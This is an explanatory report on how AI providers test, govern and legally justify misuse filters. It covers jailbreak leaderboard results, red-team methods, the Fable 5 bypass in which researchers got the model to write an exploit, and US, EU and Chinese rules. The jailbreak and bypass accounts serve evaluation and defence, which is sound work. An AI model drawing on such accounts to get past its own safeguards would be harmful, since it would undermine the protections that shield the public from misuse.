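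### The provider as judge

Anthropic and OpenAI write the criteria, assess the applicants and decide who keeps access. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The programme's page doesn't describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI also considers what an applicant could do for cybersecurity as a whole, which gives it still more discretion, because it might accept one of two equally trustworthy applicants and reject the other.

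This discretion matters more because Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan code for flaws and is available to all its enterprise customers. A rival security company needs Anthropic's permission to offer its own product with looser filters, and can't yet get it for one that lets customers prompt the model. Anthropic can fairly reply that Claude Security performs a limited task and leaves people to review the patches, much like the products it allows others to build. But rivals would have more reason to trust that reply if someone else handled their applications.

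Anthropic's published list of accepted evidence helps because it is specific enough for applicants to tell roughly whether they qualify. Government review adds a second opinion for Specialized Access, but it doesn't make the process neutral, since the government is also a customer and can restrict the models itself.

### Evidence on results

The clearest published results are the completion rates for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which measure how often the model does what its users ask but not whether those users secured their systems faster. OpenAI also reports that its researchers used the model to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google then fixed. That is a real benefit, but it came from OpenAI's own staff rather than a vetted customer.

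Neither company reports on its programme page how many applicants it has approved, rejected or removed, or how many verified accounts thieves have taken over. Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can estimate the share of attackers among verified users, and the case for looser filters depends on that share. Counting known abuses would not be enough to estimate it, because a company that monitors its customers closely will find more misuse than one that hardly looks.

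## Testing the filter

Testers need harmless requests to measure how often a filter blocks honest users, and attacks to measure how many it misses. The simplest way to measure either rate is to run the filter on a labelled test set, which is a collection of requests that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and count the mistakes. This is quick and repeatable, so a developer can do it after every change.

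A test set covers only what somebody thought to include, and many sets consist of single prompts. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. They may also miss changes in the behavior of filters that read the whole conversation, because such filters may judge a question differently after ten earlier turns.

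### How many requests a test needs

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still miss some attacks later. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter catches all 300 harmful requests in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%, so it could still miss 1 in 100. If it misses one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

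For false positives, the tester usually wants an estimate instead of an upper limit. Estimating a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

harmless requests. If the rate is 0.05% and the margin is 0.01 percentage points, $n$ is about 192,000, and the filter would flag roughly 96 of them. In a test of only 5,000 requests, it would flag two or three on average, and about 8% of the time it would flag none and look perfect.

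| Aim, at 95% confidence | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the miss rate is below 10%, with no misses | 29 harmful |
| Show that it is below 1%, with no misses | 299 harmful |
| Show that it is below 0.1%, with no misses | 2,995 harmful |
| Estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within 1 point | about 1,800 harmless |
| Estimate a 0.5% rate to within 0.1 points | about 19,100 harmless |
| Estimate a 0.05% rate to within 0.01 points | about 192,000 harmless |

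The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 300 prompts by rewording ten attacks, the filter may catch or miss all the versions of an attack together. The test could then provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a miss only show that the miss rate is below 26%.

### Why these figures don't apply to an attacker

The 1% bound applies to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test set, but attackers choose what to send. They can also keep trying and learn from each block. If a method that gets past the filter works on other requests, an attacker can reuse it, and the filter's miss rate for that person could be close to 100%.

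*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an idea of how much skill matters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. Software assembled 1,000 of these attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity.

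On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 385. If each attack counts once, the success rates were 6.3% for random attacks and 77% for guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. A tester who had used only random attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger from a competent attacker.

Neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI put the cost of finding one at more than $14,200 for these two models, compared with about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These results reflect each model's refusal training as well as its filters. The attacks used public techniques, so a team that invents its own might do better. FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard for safeguards as a minimum.

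The false-positive rate can change too. When attackers imitate a certain kind of honest request, the provider may have to block more requests of that kind. Someone who wants to obstruct an honest user can also raise the rate, for instance by putting alarming text on a web page that the user's model will read.

### Deciding what counts as a miss

Counting a filter's misses requires deciding which answers are harmful, and evaluators disagree about this much more than about refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four public benchmarks. Two language models from different companies judged about 7.1 million answers. The judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.990 for how often the audited models refused harmless prompts, but only 0.356 for how often they gave harmful answers.

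The two judges nearly agreed on the over-refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B, at 8.61% and 8.71%, but one put its rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that mixed help with disclaimers or gave only partial or indirect help.

Either Al Hasan or Biswas also read 50 of the disputed answers and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those figures add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges disagreed on every answer, so this check was probably less rigorous than it sounds.

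The choice of benchmark mattered at least as much. According to one judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.71% of harmful prompts in one benchmark and 0.22% in another. Across the models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe.

The audit tested models without separate filters, but a filter's miss rate also depends on a judgement about which answers are harmful. A company that compares two filters should use the same judge and the same definition of harm for both. When it publishes a miss rate, it should also say who or what made that judgement.

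### Silent trials on live traffic

A silent trial, such as Anthropic's shadow deployment in December 2025, runs the filter on real traffic without blocking anything. It measures how often the filter flags users' actual questions, which no test set can reproduce exactly.

To turn the flag rate into a false-positive rate, reviewers have to read what the filter flagged. That is feasible at a flag rate of 0.05%, since a million requests would produce only 500 flags. Misses are much harder to find. If 1 in 100,000 unflagged requests is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. They can start with the highest-scoring unflagged requests, but this won't find attacks that the filter scored as completely harmless.

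A silent trial also can't show how people react to a block. Honest users may rephrase after a block and set off the filter again, and attackers can learn from blocks but get no such feedback during the trial. For customers with zero data retention, the provider can count flags but may have no text to review.

### Red teams and bounties

Paying people to attack a filter can show how much work it takes to get past it, as thousands of hours of attacks did for Anthropic's 2025 system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to hire and pay such a red team. Contractors should get a wage plus a bonus for success, and should not hold shares in the company, because shareholders would profit from a launch. They need at least the resources of the attackers they stand in for, including money to buy jailbreaks.

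If a red team spends 100 hours without breaking a filter, the filter may be strong or the testers may be weak. One way to find out is to have the same testers attack an older filter with known flaws. If they can't break that one either, their failure on the new filter is only weak evidence that it is strong.

A bug bounty invites outsiders to report flaws, usually for money. It attracts people with many different skills, but nobody knows how many hours they spend searching, so developers can't estimate the filter's miss rate from a lack of reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also keep or sell it instead of reporting it.

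Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay for findings. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. These terms are unusually open, though the programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. AI Frontiers says most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

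### Government testers

Government testers can bring knowledge of weapons and intelligence work that most contractors lack. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after launch.

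Anthropic gave government testers prototypes, internal documents, and versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Ordinary attackers have none of this, so they might take far longer to find a flaw that took the testers a week, or might never find it.

The testers found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. They also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic doesn't report how long this took or how many attempts failed, so it's unclear how difficult the flaws were to find. The account dates from September 2025, and Anthropic has since redesigned its classifiers.

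This testing was voluntary. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the evaluators.

### A separate test for each tier and platform

A test result from one access tier is weak evidence about another, because the filters, the users and sometimes the model differ. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which is the same model with looser filters. OpenAI's cyber safeguards on the API differ from those in Codex, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. A test on a cloud platform has to cover the platform's own filter and the customer's chosen settings.

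Honest users' requests also differ between tiers. A filter that flags 0.05% of harmless requests from the general public might flag 5% of those from working chemists. Higher rates take fewer requests to measure. Even a small verified programme could collect the roughly 1,800 harmless requests needed to estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point.

In a verified tier, the red team should work from an approved account and try to get content that the looser filter is still supposed to block. The provider should also test how quickly its monitoring detects a stolen account, since the case for looser filters depends on keeping thieves out.

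The homework app's developer also needs to test the filters, even if the provider has tested its own thoroughly. The developer could send a few hundred real student questions through the finished app by text, photo and voice to check whether each type of input reaches a filter and whether the filter blocks history essays.

### From test results to a claim about risk

To get from a filter's miss rate to an estimate of harm, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an inability case) or that the safeguards prevent people from misusing what it can do (a control case).

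Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AISI, wrote an example control case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. Its main claim is that releasing the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three claims support this: the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices cause the harm in one known way, the safeguards keep that risk below the threshold, and the developer will keep the safeguards working.

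To support the second claim, the developer first has each member of a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. Constant account bans would interrupt this, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

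The developer then works out how much the safeguards slow a novice down. Let $Q$ be the number of requests that a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and $E(r)$ the extra days needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

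This means that the novice has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, and many people will give up first.

Suppose that ten novices a year attempt a project that takes 90 requests, and that they make three a day. Without safeguards this takes 30 days, and 20% of them persist that long. The safeguards add 60 days, and only 2% persist for 90. If one in ten of those who get that far succeeds, the expected number of successes falls from 0.2 a year to 0.02. If novices would succeed 0.01 times a year without any assistant, the assistant's contribution falls from 0.19 to 0.01. Multiplying this by the damage from one success gives the figure to compare with the threshold. (These numbers are invented, and Clymer and colleagues' full model allows for every possible length of attempt.)

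The estimate can become wrong overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In the example, the red team therefore keeps working after launch, and the developer has one month to respond. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. But that result depends on the chosen inputs, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long for a harm that takes only days.

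Many of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. It assumes a novice with less than $30,000, whereas Anthropic worried about well-resourced groups when it restricted biology on Fable 5, so a case for Fable 5 would have to cover those groups too. Still, a written case makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, a critic can challenge the estimate of how long novices persist without disputing the red team's results.

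### The suspension of Fable 5

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer has a month to deal with a new attack, whereas the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June 2026, according to a source at the company.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and write an exploit for one.

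Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

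Anthropic and the administration describe June 12 differently. Anthropic's source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official calling the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

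The order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Reuters reported that the letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Bloomberg also saw the letter but reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

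Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had selected her to see the report, but more than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated, and said a quick fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

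The bypass may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had offered Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. According to press accounts, they then demanded guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No test could have confirmed that Anthropic had met this demand, since even millions of failed attacks would only put an upper limit on the miss rate.

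The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the remaining controls ended on June 30 and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

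By then, Anthropic had trained its stricter classifier. The block rate of over 99% applies to one known technique that Anthropic built the classifier to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new techniques. Anthropic doesn't report how many trials it ran or how much false positives increased.

Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's view, not a published test result. If that summary is accurate, testers within the Commerce Department, which issued the order, thought highly of the filter that had just led to the suspension. FAR.AI's test in July partly supports the favourable view, but it counted only universal jailbreaks, and Amazon's jailbreak was narrow.

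### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure this. The scale that Anthropic has since drafted with other companies has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many different tasks |
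| Ease of weaponization | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely available online |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might score fairly high on the third if Moussouris is right that ordinary defensive questions were enough. The overall grade would depend on how the scale combines the criteria. If it added the scores, an easy trick that gives an attacker nothing new could score higher than a difficult one that unlocks a dangerous ability.

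According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's draft turns the four measures into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity grade from CJS-0 to CJS-4. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November modelled on the scores that security teams give software flaws. That system also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use.

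Other scales can rank the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, with up to four points for how many companies and models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore gains points on 0DIN's scale, but it could lose points on Anthropic's if it also unlocks weaker models that are just as useful to an attacker.

The two sides disagreed about capability gain, so a shared scale alone would not have settled the dispute. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said that older models had them too. But the scale suggests a test that could have settled this point before the order, in which several older models are given the same tasks and someone independent of both sides compares the answers.

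## Identifying the obligations that apply

To find out whether it has to run a filter, a provider must check several laws, possibly a national standard, and its own published promises. Few of these mention filters. A duty may require a *result*, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and leave the method to the provider. It may require a *process*, such as reviewing safeguards before a release, or a *published plan* that the provider then has to follow. Or it may name a *specific filter*.

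Suppose someone gets past a carefully tested classifier and obtains instructions for making a nerve agent. If the law requires the provider to prevent such outcomes, the provider may have broken it despite all the testing. If the law requires a process, the test records may be a good defence. If the provider has to follow a published plan, whether it complied depends on what it committed to in the plan. If the law only requires a certain kind of filter, the provider complied as long as that filter was running.

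| Rule | What it asks for | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Access tiers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | A result, plus some processes | August 2, 2025 (fines a year later) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any tier on the EU market, including APIs |
| California SB 53 | A published plan that the developer must follow | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | All tiers, and the developer's internal use |
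| New York RAISE Act | A published plan that the developer must follow | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | All tiers, and the developer's internal use |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Specific filters and measured results | November 1, 2025 | None in the standard itself | Apps and APIs that serve the public |

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law applies to companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The homework app's developer doesn't train models, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

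*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews them before deployment and how it uses outsiders to assess them. The law doesn't mention filters on prompts or answers, so a company could rely on refusal training alone if its framework described that approach.

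But if a company promises in its framework to run a classifier on its most capable models, it is legally obliged to do so. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the penalty for not following one's own framework is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the main duties begin, so it won't worry a large company. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate. A company can drop a promise by changing its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

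SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers much less than current filters do. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The definition probably excludes an attack that a hacker runs using an exploit written by a model, because a person is directing it. So the law alone gives companies little reason to run many of the cybersecurity filters described earlier.

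The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A provider can therefore argue that an answer was already in a textbook, but not that a free open-weight model would have given it. This makes the availability of open models a weaker argument for permissive filters, at least as a legal defence.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Misuse counts as a critical safety incident only if it has caused harm. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026 caused no known harm, so the law would not have required Anthropic to report it, even though the federal government thought it serious enough to take the model off the market.

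SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company claimed that its weapons filter checked all traffic when it checked only 60%, the state could penalize the company even if its framework never promised full coverage. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. Because of these redactions, outsiders might not learn a filter's thresholds.

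SB 53 applies to every access tier, because it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, and a verified penetration tester is a third party just as a member of the public is. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model is exempt, so giving a red team an unfiltered version doesn't count as deployment. The framework that the law requires must also cover risks from the company's internal use of the model.

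The law doesn't require the same safeguards in every tier, however. A company may also be able to loosen a filter without publishing anything new. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, but its own framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial. Since loosening a filter doesn't change the model, the company could reasonably conclude that no report is due.

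### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

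The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's duty to write, publish and follow a framework. But New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. A statement that the company uses classifiers where appropriate might satisfy California, but New York could reasonably expect the company to say which models the classifiers run on and what they block. No court has had to decide what the different wording requires, since the act isn't yet in force.

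New York gives developers less time to report incidents, 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. It defines an incident the same way California does, so a jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't have to be reported in New York either.

The act also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners and contacts, but the act doesn't require it to describe safeguards. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Someone harmed by a failed filter can't sue under the RAISE Act, though other laws may still apply.

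New York also defines deployment the same way California does, so moving a dangerous model to a verified tier doesn't exempt it from the act.

### California's rules for auditors

Neither state requires companies to prove to an outsider that their filters work. Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026, are meant to make such proof easier to obtain and trust. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment of AI risks.

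The final text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) does not require any developer to get an assessment. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Companies may pay these organizations market rates for an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive for bias, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

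The other law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), regulates auditors. The state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that could impair their objectivity. As CIO Dive notes, companies can already seek independent testing, so a developer that wants its filter examined doesn't have to wait until 2029.

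SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law". Since SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a filter promised in a framework should qualify as such a control. An auditor could then check whether the filter runs wherever the company said it would. But SB 813 doesn't specify which access tiers an audit must include, so a company could have its public filter audited but not its verified programme. Readers should therefore check an audit's scope before relying on its conclusion.

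### The European Union's duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a result. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A provider can't meet this duty just by following a modest plan, because the plan has to address the risk. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

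The act leaves the choice of safeguards open, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. The chapter's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and staging access, for instance by limiting an API to vetted users at first. A signatory could choose other safeguards, but without a filter it would have to explain how they withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

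The act applies to models placed on the EU market, whether through an API or as a download, so a verified tier is not exempt. Under the Code, companies should consider their release strategy when choosing safeguards, so a looser filter for vetted users could be appropriate if the vetting reduces the risk enough.

### China's numerical limits

China's rules are the most specific about filters. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It is a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they register and test services capable of shaping public opinion, so providers have good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, warns that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies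 compete so hard and update their models so often.

| What the assessor measures | Limit | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | 300 questions from a bank of 500 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | 300 questions from a bank of 500 |
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | At least 90% | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 |

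The 90% limit is in the main text, while the two refusal limits are in an appendix of reference methods for assessment. The main text also gives the principle behind the refusal limits, which is that the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and that "all other questions shall be answered". A provider that blocks too much therefore falls short of the standard, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no limit on false positives.

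The questions the model should refuse cover subjects such as subverting state power, harming the national image, pornography and discrimination. Those it should answer cover many of the same subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender. A filter that blocked every question about the Chinese government might do well on the first set but would do badly on the second. Specialized models are an exception. A medical model, for example, can refuse political questions altogether, and the assessor then tests whether it does.

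A model can pass despite a serious gap, because the required 95% refusal rate is an average over all subjects. The bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks, including promoting terrorism. If a model answered all 20 terrorism questions and refused the other 480, it would score 96% and pass. The list of 31 risks also has no separate entry for chemical or biological weapons. The standard mostly covers political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content, and a provider worried about weapons would need a miss rate much lower than 5%.

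The limits apply to the model more clearly than to its filters. The 90% limit applies to the model's text before any other processing, so an output filter can't help a provider reach it. The appendix refers to "the model's refusal rate" and doesn't specify whether a block by a separate filter counts toward it. A provider that relies on filters should settle this with the assessor before the test.

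The standard separately requires an input filter. Providers must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect what users enter, and must tell users that repeated illegal or unhealthy inputs will lead to measures such as suspension. The provider decides how many such inputs trigger these measures. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard also requires a check on the output, using methods such as keyword lists. The assessment methods specify a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated every week. These rules specify the kind of filter and some of its contents, but not how many harmful requests it may miss.

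The standard covers API services, because its definition of a provider includes those who offer "programmable interfaces". Its limits are no looser for a public API than for a consumer app. But it defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so a company's internal tool seems to fall outside it, and a closed programme for vetted laboratories might too.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

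Companies have also made their own commitments, which can be more specific than the law. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold. The ASL-3 standard specified a result, protection against determined misuse. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says this standard led it to develop its filters. The standard applied to every access tier, with exemptions for vetted customers.

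Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, changed this approach. One reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also concluded that it might not be able to meet the highest safety levels alone, and that governments were unlikely to help soon.

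The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". One of the first goals was to develop a way of attacking its own systems that would find more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty had found. If Anthropic misses a goal, it will publish a poor grade for itself, which is a weaker sanction than having to withhold a model.

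In return, the policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, who might misuse them and how its safeguards reduce the risk. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. The public could learn more about a filter from these reports than SB 53 requires Anthropic to disclose. Anthropic did not announce any plan to remove its existing filters, and it had been improving them since 2025. Still, version 3 is less definite than the old policy about whether Anthropic must keep a filter.

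That person should also read Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub that it uses this framework to comply with SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". The duty to follow one's own framework therefore seems to apply to the compliance framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would damage Anthropic's reputation but might not violate SB 53, unless the company had also misled the public about it.

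The compliance framework covers offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation, which the Transparency Hub does not list among the voluntary policy's thresholds. The framework may therefore commit Anthropic to more on cybersecurity than California's SB 53 requires, since the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It is uncertain whether the state could enforce these extra commitments, because SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

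### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it deploys models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Models with "Critical" capability would also need safeguards during development. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards achieve the promised result. The framework treats limiting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard, so OpenAI can loosen filters in a verified tier if it thinks vetting users makes up for the weaker filtering.

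The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on process. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. Filters can be part of that case, but the framework doesn't prescribe them for every model. A release to selected customers is also external, so it would presumably need a review.

xAI, the developer of Grok, chose a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is almost the same as China's 95% refusal rate, and it is easy for an outsider to understand. It also has similar weaknesses. The result depends on which queries xAI tests, and a model could meet the criterion by refusing everything, since the criterion has no matching limit on refusing harmless questions. The framework described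 filters on inputs and outputs as one of the company's safeguards, but xAI could also reach the target through refusal training. A result on the public model wouldn't show that a tier with different safeguards met it as well.

### A proposed rule for looser filters

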